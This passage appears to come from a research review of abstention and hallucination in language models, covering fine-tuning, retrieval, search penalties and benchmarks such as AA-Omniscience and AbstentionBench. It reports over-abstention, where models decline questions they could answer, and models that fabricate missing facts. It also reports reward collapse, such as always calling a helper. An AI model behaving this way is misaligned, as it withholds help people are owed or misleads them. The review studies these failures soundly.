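| Test | Claims per reply | Share of claims that are right | Right claims per reply | Wrong claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, before | 16.6 | 28.7% | 4.8 | 11.8 |
| Biographies, after | 8.0 | 75.7% | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| LongFact, before | 22.6 | 89.9% | 20.3 | 2.3 |
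| LongFact, after | 14.7 | 97.3% | 14.3 | 0.4 |

The shorter replies are better in every way on biographies, but on LongFact, whose questions the model could already answer well, the model lost about three correct claims for each incorrect one it avoided.

Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to keep replies informative. The first rewarded the model when a judge found its reply more informative than the original model's, but this did not increase the number of claims. The second rewarded the model for making as many claims as the original model. Replies grew longer late in training, but this method had the lowest accuracy of those tried.

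### Trying again after an abstention

A system can still answer a question after first abstaining. In *Post-Abstention*, Varshney and Baral (2023) let a system retry the questions it had declined and answer those where its confidence now passed the threshold. Lowering the threshold would also let the system answer more questions, so they compared the risk of the two approaches at the same coverage.

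They tried two automatic methods. One rewords the question ten times and combines the answers. The other has a second model recheck the original model's ten best candidates, which helps when the right answer is among them but not ranked first. They also considered showing a person two to five candidates to choose from.

Retrying the questions a system had declined to answer gave a small benefit. On SQuAD, a reading test, a system with a confidence threshold of 0.48 answered 69.9% of the questions, with an error rate of 21.9% on those answers. Retrying raised the share answered to 80.9% and the error rate to 24.8%. Lowering the threshold to answer the same share would have given an error rate of 25.8%, one percentage point higher. The paper's headline improvement of 21.81 on this test is the sum of such differences over many thresholds, not a 22-point drop in the error rate.

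The study used a model with only 11 million parameters, so the size of the benefit for modern models is unknown. The design also needs candidate answers to recheck, and a model trained to say "I don't know" may not have written any.

### Questions that the material covers only in part

Sometimes the right response is to answer one part of a question and decline another. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this in a November 2026 pilot with three-part questions, mostly about UK immigration and studying abroad. Each question came with reference material that covered one, two or all three parts. In one case, the material included the rule that visa applicants must pay a health surcharge but not what the payment covers, which makes it easy to guess that healthcare is then free.

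By default, both models filled most of the gaps. Adding two short instructions in one passage of the prompt almost ended this. The instructions told the models to use only the material and to say so when it didn't cover a part.

| Result | Claude Haiku 4.5, default / instructed | Llama 3.1 8B, default / instructed |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts given an unsupported claim | 71% / 0% | 90% / 6% |
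| Covered parts withheld | 0% / 0% | 1% / 7% |
| Covered parts answered with an unsupported addition | 25% / 2% | 26% / 8% |

For Llama, the instruction prevented roughly 150 unsupported claims and made the model withhold about 17 parts that the material covered. That looks like a good trade, though some of the 150 claims may have been true and useful, because the study counts even correct additions from the model's own knowledge as failures. Omitting such claims may still be better in immigration advice, where rules change.

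The scores also depend heavily on the judge. Many of the remaining failures overstated the material, such as turning "most programmes require 6.5" into a flat requirement of 6.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed many of these as the judge. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the measured rate of unsupported additions under the instruction rose from 2% to 17% for Haiku and from 8% to 19% for Llama. The pilot has only 30 cases, all by one author, so the percentages are rough.

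Graders also need a rule for hedged answers. Mohammadi counts "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" as a claim, because it still gives the reader X. A grader that treats any "I don't know" as an abstention would miss such claims. RAGAS, an automatic score, has the opposite problem. It marks "I don't have that information" as unsupported, which penalizes a model for correctly withholding an answer.

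### How a partial answer should count toward coverage

Ordinary coverage counts a question as either answered or unanswered, so a vague reply and a full one both score 1. Suppose a reply makes ten equally informative claims, seven true and three false. An edited version keeps five of the true claims, makes the sixth vaguer so that it retains 70% of its information, and drops the seventh. It also keeps one false claim and drops the other two.

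| Measure | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 100% | 100% |
| Claims kept | 100% | 70% |
| Information kept | 100% | 67% |
| True information kept | 100% | 81% |
| Risk (share of claims that are false) | 30% | 14% |

The third row corresponds to Goren and colleagues' coverage. Coverage is useful for comparing methods, but it counts the information in false claims, so removing an error lowers it just as removing a fact does. The fourth row is a better measure of lost helpfulness. The missing 19% is the correct information that the editing removed, which makes it the partial-answer version of Yang and colleagues' over-conservativeness score.

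Comparisons at matched coverage should then match systems on how much information their answers give, not just on how many questions they answer. Otherwise, a system that answers every question with a decade will seem to beat one that answers every question with an exact date, because the decades are more often right. For short questions, researchers can report exact, less specific, wrong and declined replies separately, as in the table for DRAG, so they don't have to choose a weight for vague answers.

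A reply with no claims should count as an abstention with zero coverage, but Wang and colleagues count it as correct on long questions. Qwen3 4B's accuracy on biographies rose from 5% to 44% by that measure. However, human graders found that the trained model declined about 30% of the requests, so refusals may account for most of the reported gain.

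## Retrieval and tools in place of abstention

A model connected to a search engine or a document collection can look up an answer instead of answering from memory or abstaining. This can let it correctly answer a question it would otherwise have declined, but each search takes time and costs money, and the text it returns may be useless or wrong.

Chow's rule extends easily to this case. As before, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −λ and an abstention 0, and the model has probability p of being right from memory. Suppose a search leads to a right answer with probability r and a wrong one with probability w, and the model abstains if it finds nothing useful. If the search costs k, the three options earn on average:

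- Answering from memory: p(1 + λ) − λ
- Abstaining: 0
- Searching: r − λw − k

Suppose the error penalty is 3, a search leads to a right answer 85% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time, and each search deducts 0.10 from the score. Searching then scores 0.85 − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.60 on average. The table applies this to the five groups of questions used earlier to illustrate Chow's rule.

| Chance of being right from memory | Answer | Abstain | Search |
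|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | **0.80** | 0 | 0.60 |
| 85% | 0.40 | 0 | **0.60** |
| 70% | −0.20 | 0 | **0.60** |
| 40% | −1.40 | 0 | **0.60** |
| 10% | −2.60 | 0 | **0.60** |

The threshold for answering from memory rises from 75% to 90%, and the model should search for everything below it. With 200 questions in each group, the model gives 870 right answers and 50 wrong ones. Without search, its best result was 360 right and 40 wrong, with 600 questions declined.

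Abstaining without a search is still the best choice for some questions. If the penalty for searching is above 0.70 in this example, the model should follow Chow's rule without searching. If a search on an obscure subject leads to a right answer 30% of the time and a wrong one 15% of the time, it loses points on average even with no penalty for searching.

### Stopping instead of searching

Honesty fine-tuning usually teaches a model to choose between answering and abstaining, with no option to search. In the example, such a model would decline the 600 questions in the bottom three groups, although with search it would have answered 510 of them correctly and only 30 wrongly. These abstentions don't count as over-abstentions by the usual definition, because the model probably couldn't have answered most of the questions from memory, but they still leave users without answers that search could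 have provided.

At least one commercial model often abstains when it could search. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested five commercial models on 400 multiple-choice questions, each with an option to abstain. Some questions covered widely known facts, and others covered news from after the models' training. With their vendors' search tools available, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on over 90% of the news questions and 1% of the familiar ones. Mistral Small searched on 20% of the news questions and often abstained instead. The study tested finished products, so it can't show whether abstention training caused this.

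Even the two selective models relied partly on wording. Their score for searching when needed fell from about 0.72 to between 0.57 and 0.58 on news questions with no explicit reference to time.

Developers can add search to a model that already abstains by having software treat "I don't know" as a request to search and then retry the question. Over-abstention then leads to an unnecessary search instead of a lost answer, provided the model uses the results.

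### A retrieval token instead of "I don't know"

Labruna, Campos and Azkune (2024), in *When to Retrieve*, built this idea into the training. Their method, Adapt-LLM, resembles honesty fine-tuning with a different target for unknown questions:

1. Llama 2 7B answers each training question once, without documents.
2. If it is right, the reference answer becomes the target.
3. If it is wrong, the target is a special token that makes the software retrieve a passage.
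4. Each question the model got wrong also yields a second example, which includes a relevant passage and has the reference answer as its target.

They trained one version on Natural Questions and another on SQuAD, then tested both on PopQA:

| Version | Right, trained on Natural Questions | Right, trained on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieves | 21.4% | 21.2% |
| Always retrieves | 35.9% | 36.6% |
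| Adapt-LLM | 36.8% | 38.2% |

Adapt-LLM requested a passage for 82% to 84% of the questions, and its accuracy was less than two points higher than that of constant retrieval. Its main advantage is therefore that it skips about a sixth of the searches.

Some of that small gain came from ignoring unhelpful text. The version trained on Natural Questions correctly answered 62.4% of the questions it chose to answer from memory, while the model that always retrieves correctly answered 55.7% of the same questions.

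Adapt-LLM also made unnecessary requests. The version that never retrieves gave correct answers to 14.7% of the questions for which Adapt-LLM, trained on Natural Questions, had requested a passage, or about 120 of every 1,000 test questions. A model trained to say "I don't know" instead of requesting a passage would have lost those answers, while Adapt-LLM could still have answered the questions correctly.

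The retriever limited accuracy more than the model did. On SQuAD questions, Adapt-LLM got 89.4% right when given the passage known to contain the answer, but only 22.5% with the passage the retriever ranked first.

### Paying for each search

Adapt-LLM needs labels for what the model knows. Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025), in *Pay-Per-Search Models Are Abstention Models*, avoid these labels by using reinforcement learning to penalize unnecessary searches. Their method, MASH, multiplies a reward of 1 for a right answer by this penalty. If the model searches only when it has to, its searches show which questions it can't answer alone. Developers can then turn it into an abstaining model by removing the search tool and counting any attempt to search as "I don't know".

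In the strictest version, if any reply in a group is right without searching, every reply that searched earns 0. If the right replies all needed a search, those that used more searches than necessary earn less. For example, a right reply with two searches earns 0.87 when another needed only one.

A penalty taken from an earlier method, OTC, reduces the reward by only about a tenth for one unnecessary search. With that penalty, the model learned to search on nearly every Natural Questions item.

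Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B on 1,000 examples with a randomly chosen number of searches, so that it would try different strategies. Without this step, the strict penalty made the model stop searching altogether on two of the three question sets.

| Training | Natural Questions: right / searches per question | HotpotQA: right / searches per question |
|---|---|---|
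| No search tool | 26.0% / 0 | 26.5% / 0 |
| Search without a penalty | 57.3% / 1.00 | 56.3% / 3.00 |
| MASH, lenient penalty | 59.8% / 1.00 | 55.4% / 1.14 |
| MASH, strict penalty | 56.4% / 0.64 | 53.3% / 1.10 |

On Natural Questions, the strict penalty leads to 36 fewer searches and 3.4 fewer right answers per 100 questions than the lenient one. The strict penalty is worthwhile if avoiding a search is worth more than about a tenth of a right answer.

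The team then removed the search tool and compared MASH with models trained to abstain. The last two columns cover questions that the base model always got wrong and always got right, respectively, so the last column measures over-abstention.

| Method, Natural Questions without search | Right, all questions | Right, attempted questions | Always-wrong questions declined | Always-right questions declined |
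|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASH, strict penalty | 20.9% | 57.4% | 85.4% | 19.3% |
| DPO | 22.3% | 56.2% | 84.5% | 12.9% |
| Absolute | 21.7% | 43.3% | 67.7% | 19.6% |
| Multisample | 14.7% | 54.8% | 87.9% | 35.8% |

MASH nearly matches DPO, the best of the abstention methods, without using information about what the model knows. It over-abstains more than DPO, and the gap is wider on HotpotQA, where MASH declined 30.9% of the questions the model always got right and DPO declined 12.4%. With search on, however, these abstentions become unnecessary searches rather than lost answers.

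Search also adds wrong answers. Per 1,000 Natural Questions items, the DPO model gives about 223 right answers and 174 wrong ones and declines the rest. MASH with search gives about 564 right answers, and most of the other 436 are presumably wrong, because its reward gives no credit for abstaining after a failed search. That is about 341 more right answers than the DPO model and up to 262 more wrong ones. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, the DPO model, which abstains instead of searching, is better.

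A search agent still needs the option to abstain. *To Answer or to Abstain* points out that developers mostly train such agents with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. In that study, the agent can finish with either an answer or a statement that the evidence is insufficient.

Gul and colleagues also tried a perfect helper that supplied the reference answer on request. In every run, the model learned within 50 training steps to ask for help every time, even under the strict penalty. They infer that reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining would fail in the same way. This inference is too strong, because Wei and colleagues' TruthRL produced models that abstained selectively. Still, Gul and colleagues' result resembles the collapse reported in *KARL*.

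### Too many searches or too few

Small changes to the reward can push a model to search always or hardly ever. *MMSearch-R1* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images using search. Its training combined a penalty for searching with a balanced set of questions. When the researchers removed either one, the model soon searched on nearly every question and earned only a slightly higher reward.

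*ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) tested the same kind of penalty, which cuts the reward for the answer by 10% if the model uses a tool. The penalty made the model "tool-shy", so it searched too little on questions that required outside knowledge. Rewarding the model for every search raised the search rate to about 100%. The two studies reached different conclusions about whether a penalty is enough, perhaps because their training questions differed.

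A reward can also depend on whether a search was needed. *Search-G1* (2026) gives extra credit to a direct answer when the model's own knowledge is sufficient, and to an answer that used search when the search was necessary and the model relied on the results. It applies a limited penalty for repeated searches. The method periodically recalculates the estimates behind these credits because they go out of date as the model learns. Outdated labels cause a similar problem in honesty fine-tuning.

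Searching too much can also make a model answer when it should abstain. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with and without search on 1,188 questions. Half had answers, and the other half were about unknown facts, relied on false premises or left out necessary information.

| Average over nine models | Without search | With search |
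|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions answered correctly | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Cost per correct response, in tokens | 382 | 765 |

The paper's headline figures, a 24.0% gain in answers and a 12.8% loss in abstention, are relative changes, equal to 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points. Most of the loss comes from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, which declined only 27.5% of the unanswerable questions when it could search. For the other eight models, the average share of unanswerable questions declined fell from 52.7% to 50.2%, so search gave them many more right answers and led them to answer few more unanswerable questions.

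Xie and colleagues raised the maximum number of searches for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19. Its accuracy on answerable questions peaked at a limit of about seven, while it abstained less and less often on unanswerable ones as the limit rose. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of these effects may differ in current ones.

### When unhelpful passages cause over-abstention

Retrieved text can also make a model decline questions it could have answered without it. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 7B ten passages that were related to a question but didn't answer it. Among the questions the model had usually answered correctly without passages, the share it declined rose from zero to 35.5%.

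They tried two kinds of fine-tuning. R-Tuning used questions without passages. In-context fine-tuning included passages in the training prompts, in one of four ways:

- Unhelpful passages only, with "I don't know" as the target if the model didn't know the answer itself.
- Helpful passages only, always with the reference answer as the target.
- Helpful and unhelpful passages together, always with the reference answer as the target.
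- A mixture of the examples with only unhelpful passages and the examples with both kinds together.

Each cell below gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined, worked out from the published scores.

| Version | No passages | Ten unhelpful passages | One helpful, nine unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40 / 57 / 3 | 11 / 53 / 36 | 86 / 14 / 0 |
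| R-Tuning | 32 / 49 / 19 | 8 / 20 / 72 | 79 / 14 / 7 |
| In-context, unhelpful only | 40 / 49 / 10 | 33 / 24 / 42 | 64 / 13 / 23 |
| In-context, helpful only | 44 / 56 / 0 | 40 / 60 / 0 | 83 / 17 / 0 |
| In-context, both kinds together | 44 / 56 / 0 | 43 / 57 / 0 | 82 / 18 / 0 |
| In-context, mixture | 41 / 58 / 2 | 41 / 53 / 6 | 83 / 17 / 0 |

With ten unhelpful passages, R-Tuning nearly doubled over-abstention, to 67.8%, while in-context training on unhelpful passages reduced it to 27.0%. The in-context version also answered correctly 25 percentage points more often than R-Tuning, and wrongly only 4 points more often.

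The same training did harm when one passage contained the answer. The model declined 23% of the questions, and its share of right answers was 22 percentage points lower than the original model's, yet it made almost as many errors. Its training had tied "I don't know" to what the model itself remembered, so it often ignored a passage that would have helped. If software ran a search whenever this model abstained, the model might decline again even when the search found the answer.

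Which version is better therefore depends on how often the retriever finds a helpful passage. If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, training on the mixture is better than training on unhelpful passages alone when the retriever finds one for more than about 60% of questions.

Zhou and colleagues reduced over-abstention further with thresholds on the model's uncertainty. Their system first checks whether the model is confident without the passages and how much the passages change its confidence. It considers abstaining only if neither the model nor the passages seem to supply an answer. With ten unhelpful passages, over-abstention was 17.6%, compared with 46.2% when the same fine-tuned model used a single threshold, and the share of questions handled properly rose from 67.3% to 72.9%. The main test covered only this difficult case, in which none of the passages help.

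### Judging whether the passages are enough

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows why abstaining whenever the retrieved text doesn't contain the answer would lose many right answers. The paper calls a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged this for each question, and its judgments matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

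Even with insufficient context, leading models of the time answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, and sometimes the text supplied one missing step. Other correct answers were lucky guesses, for example on yes-or-no questions.

Joren and colleagues therefore fed both the model's stated confidence and whether the retrieved context was sufficient into a simple statistical model that predicts errors, then withheld answers that scored below an adjustable threshold. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised accuracy on attempted answers by more than 10 points for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA at the strictest settings, and by more than 5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of questions. It made no difference for Gemma on MuSiQue, where the model got few questions right.

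Fine-tuning worked much worse. The team trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with passages. In two of the three versions, they replaced 20% of the answers with "I don't know", at random in one and only where the context was insufficient in the other. All versions in the table had passages at test time.

| Version | MuSiQue: right / wrong / declined | HotpotQA: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
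| Not fine-tuned | 28.8 / 59.4 / 11.8 | 46.6 / 44.2 / 9.2 |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 31.4 / 68.6 / 0 | 43.4 / 56.6 / 0 |
| 20% "I don't know", at random | 23.0 / 75.8 / 1.2 | 41.6 / 57.6 / 0.8 |
| 20% "I don't know", insufficient context | 23.0 / 74.8 / 2.2 | 41.2 / 56.8 / 2.0 |

Both versions trained to abstain gave fewer right answers and more wrong ones than the model without fine-tuning, and they abstained less. The low abstention rates may be due to the training targets, only a fifth of which were "I don't know", although the original model got more than half of the MuSiQue questions wrong. A low share of such examples makes a model more likely to answer. Joren and colleagues also found that results varied widely between checkpoints, so these results are weak evidence against fine-tuning in general.

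### What an instruction to abstain costs

Developers often just tell the model to abstain if the passages don't contain enough information. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, measured the drawbacks of this instruction. He tested three models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, pairing each question with several sets of passages.

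When the passages contained the answer, the instruction lowered the answer rate from 91.7% to 79.3%. It turned 378 answers into abstentions, and 45.8% of those answers (about 173) had been correct. Without the instruction, about 57% of the models' answers exactly matched the reference, so the abstentions were only somewhat better targeted than random ones would have been.

The instruction did prevent errors when the answer was missing from the passages, because the models then answered almost none of the questions. It worked poorly when Setiawan edited one passage to support a wrong answer, for example by replacing a singer's name. He therefore tested three stronger checks. The first asks the model to reason about whether the passages are sufficient. The second makes it abstain if its answer conflicts with what it confidently says from memory. The third uses a separate language model to look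 for passages that contradict its memory.

| Method | Questions answered, misleading passage | Questions answered, good passages | Right answers lost, good passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% | baseline |
| Instruction plus reasoning | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Comparison with memory | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Contradiction check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

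The last column counts abstentions on questions the model answered correctly under the plain instruction. Comparing answers with memory gave the best protection against misleading passages but lost half the right answers when the passages were good. This removes much of the benefit of retrieval, since a passage is most useful when the model's memory is wrong.

The wording of a conversation can affect abstention as much as the evidence does. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave search agents evidence that neither supported nor refuted a claim. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss abstained 41.3 percentage points more often when a user insisted on the claim. Google's Gemma abstained 31.9 points less often when an earlier assistant reply had stated the claim confidently. The insisting user also asked the agent to confirm the claim, so the increase for gpt-oss may reflect that request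 rather than pressure.

### The price of looking things up

Xie and colleagues measure resource use in generated tokens, counting each search as 500 tokens and each token the model reads as a quarter of a token. Search doubled the average token use per correct response, but it raised the share of all questions handled correctly only from about 55% to 58%, because gains on answerable questions came with losses on unanswerable ones. Each additional correct response therefore used more tokens than the average one, about 7,500 by a rough estimate from the published averages. This figure would be lower in ordinary use if fewer questions were unanswerable.

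Systems that search at length use far more tokens. OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research used about 38,900 tokens per correct response, 221 times as many as GPT-4o mini without search. Searches that depend on one another must also run in sequence, so a user whose question needs three such searches has to wait for all three.

Searching also makes the answer depend on someone else's text, so the model may repeat a false claim from a web page, which it can't do if it abstains. When Setiawan's models answered from misleading passages under the plain instruction, 63% of their answers repeated the planted error. A retriever ranks passages by relevance, so it may rank a false passage as highly as a true one.

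## Observation of released models and their users

Outside testers can count how often a commercial model answers correctly, answers incorrectly or declines, although they rarely know how its developer trained it. These tests cover much larger models than most training experiments do.

### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Version 1.1, launched in October 2026, has 3,000. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm dropped questions that had become too easy, fixed faulty ones and added new ones, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. Models answer without tools, and GPT-5.6 Luna grades each reply as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

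The firm publishes accuracy, a net score and a hallucination rate. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partial + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon an accuracy of 58% and a hallucination rate of 11%. The hallucination rate excludes correct answers from its denominator, so it is neither the share of all questions answered wrongly nor the share of given answers that are wrong. Of the 42% of replies that weren't fully correct, 11% were wrong, so the model answered about 4.6% of all questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered about 37%.

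The same arithmetic works for other models. The Claude figures below are partly derived from published net scores, and all converted figures are approximate because of rounding.

| Model, version 1.1 | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
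| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

OpenAI's models also guess often. GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 50%, the same as Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both released in November. Only Claude Fable 5.2 had higher accuracy than GPT-6.2 Astra. If GPT-6.2 Astra answered 65% to 75% of the questions correctly, it answered 15% to 21% incorrectly.

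Which model is best depends on how much harm an error does. This table subtracts different penalties for each wrong answer:

| Error penalty | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | 58 | 65 | **68** |
| 1 (the published net score) | 46 | **54** | 48 | 46 |
| 3 | 42 | **44** | 13 | 2 |
| 9 | **29** | 16 | −91 | −130 |

Claude Fable 5.1 would score highest on a quiz. Gemini 4 Argon would be the safest choice in a clinic, where either Claude model would do worse than a model that never answered. The comparison is a little unfair to the Claude models because nobody told any of the models how errors would be penalized. A model that answers freely by default may be more careful when told that errors carry a heavy penalty, although the experiments on stated penalties suggest that most models adjust very little.

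### When recovering lost answers raises the hallucination rate

Because this hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total of wrong answers and abstentions, reducing over-abstention can raise it. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and 100 wrong, and declines 300. Its hallucination rate is 100/400, or 25%. Its developer then gets it to answer 200 of the declined questions, all correctly. The model now gets 800 right and declines 100, so its hallucination rate is 100/200, or 50%. The rate has doubled even though users get the same number of wrong answers and 200 more correct ones.

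The effect also appears in the firm's overall Intelligence Index, in which accuracy counts for 10% and the share of non-correct replies that aren't wrong counts for 5%. If Claude Fable 5.1 turned one percentage point of its abstentions into right answers, the accuracy gain would add 0.10 points to its index score. But its hallucination rate would also rise by about two percentage points, which would subtract roughly the same amount, so the score would barely change. Gemini 4 Carbon makes so few errors that it would keep most of the gain.

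A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model is useful. In an earlier set of results listed by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model of that size can't answer many questions correctly, and it probably declined nearly all the ones it didn't know.

Figures like these are easy to misreport. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) attributes that rate to Carbon on version 1.1, but the firm's own figure is 11%. Converting 11% into a share of all questions gives at least 4.3%, however the published numbers were rounded, so it doesn't fully explain the difference. The article also calls the rate the lowest among models that get at least 45% of questions right. That model is Gemini 4 Argon, whose rate is 4%, so the article probably attributes Argon's figure to Carbon.

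### Caution changes from one model to the next

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Anthropic's models led because they hallucinated less, while OpenAI's and xAI's owed their scores to higher accuracy. A year later, Anthropic had the most accurate models and Google had the most cautious ones, so a company's reputation for caution doesn't reliably predict how cautious its next model will be.

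OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA in a September 2025 post accompanying the paper by Kalai and colleagues.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The newer model gave two percentage points fewer right answers and 49 points fewer wrong ones than the older model, or about 24 fewer errors for each right answer lost. That is a good tradeoff for almost any use. But the two models differ in much more than their tendency to abstain, so the two-point drop doesn't measure how many right answers were lost to abstention training. The newer model may have been able to answer more questions correctly than the older one, but abstained on some of them.

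Google's models show a similar pattern. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon got 50% right on the older version of the test, with a hallucination rate of 15%. Google's previous large model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 55% right, although Argon scored 23 points higher on the overall index. Argon may have given fewer right answers because it over-abstains, but it may also be smaller, or trained more for coding and less for trivia.

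On that version, GPT-6 Astra got 63% right with a hallucination rate of 51%, and its overall score was almost the same as Argon's (43 and 42). Per 100 questions, Astra gave 13 more right answers and about 11 more wrong ones. Argon suits a user who minds an error slightly more than they value a right answer, and Astra suits most other users.

Argon's hallucination rate fell from 15% on the old version of the test to 4% on the new one, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed. Nothing in the published results suggests that Google retrained Argon in between. The drop may come from the new questions or from changes in grading, so a ten-point difference between two tests is weak evidence about the models.

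There is little sign that developers trained on the published questions. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private parts of version 1.1 differed by only 0.2 points on average.

### Whether the model knew the answer

An abstention in these tests doesn't show whether the model knew the answer. Carbon answered 10 percentage points more questions correctly than Argon and about 2.5 points more incorrectly, and it declined or partly answered about 12.5 points fewer. The published scores don't show whether both models know the same facts. If they do, Argon is severely over-abstaining, because the answers it withholds would be right about 80% of the time. If Carbon knows more, Argon may not be withholding any correct answers.

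Asking the declined questions again and requiring an answer would help settle this, as Pan and colleagues did for their Refusal Index. Kalai and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with GPT-5-mini, which almost stopped abstaining when only correct answers earned credit.

Most of the answers the model added under the new prompt were wrong, but the correct ones made up about a quarter of all the questions it could get right. The model had therefore been abstaining on a fair share of what it knew. This estimate is rough because the new prompt may also have changed some of the answers the model was already giving.

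GPT-4o withheld far more of its right answers, 65%, in the study where models answered first and could then abstain. These results vary too much for anyone to estimate how many right answers Argon withheld on the half of the questions it didn't fully answer.

Partial answers add to the uncertainty, because the hallucination rate treats a correct but incomplete answer the same way as "I don't know".

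### Reasoning training and AbstentionBench

Some questions shouldn't get a direct answer from any model, however much it knows. For example, a dog owner might ask how much of a drug to give when the vet has prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram, without saying what the dog weighs. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, along with answerable ones. The unanswerable questions leave out necessary facts, rest on a false premise, or are subjective, unclear, unsolved or too recent for the model's training data.

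Kirichenko and colleagues count a reply as an abstention if it expresses doubt, asks for clarification or answers only part of the question, which is a broader definition than most of the training studies use. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified the replies and matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

In a comparison of two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from, reasoning training reduced abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average. Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before answering. The two tested were a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning and s1.1, which is based on Qwen2.5 32B.

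Accuracy on answerable math and science questions rose, so the decline was not a general loss of ability. The researchers made some of these questions unanswerable by deleting the facts needed to solve them, and the reasoning models often invented the missing facts.

Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens had a similar effect. The model solved more of the answerable problems, but it abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable problems and less often on another. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

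The reward may be the cause. Kirichenko and colleagues tested published checkpoints of Tülu 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1, after each training stage. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training made it abstain more on most kinds of unanswerable question, though less when the context was missing. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then reduced abstention. Shi and colleagues found the same side effect in their own training runs.

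The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their chains of thought and then gave a definite answer anyway. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models without causing many more mistaken abstentions.

However, reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model answer everything. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, even though Artificial Analysis ran it with reasoning set to high. That benchmark asks about facts the model may not know, while AbstentionBench mostly asks questions that have no proper answer, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other. The models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested on AbstentionBench are also from 2024 and 2025.

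AbstentionBench provides less evidence on over-abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues found that precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, was generally high, so they concentrated on the unanswerable questions that models failed to decline. But precision can be high even when a model declines many questions it should answer. Suppose a model declines 600 of 900 unanswerable questions and 50 of 100 answerable ones. Its precision is 600/650, or 92%, although it declined half of the answerable questions. The share of answerable questions that a model declines would be more informative, and the share it declines among questions whose answers it knows would be better still.

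### How people respond to doubt

User studies have mostly tested hedged answers rather than bare abstentions. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its replies opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", people trusted the system less and agreed with it less often. Their own answers were more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer of the system's mistakes, though they still accepted some.

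The wording mattered. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects in the same direction, which weren't statistically significant.

Without such warnings, people tend to trust models too much. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that users overestimated how often a model's answers were right when they read its normal explanations. Longer explanations made users more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's confidence brought users' estimates closer to its actual accuracy.

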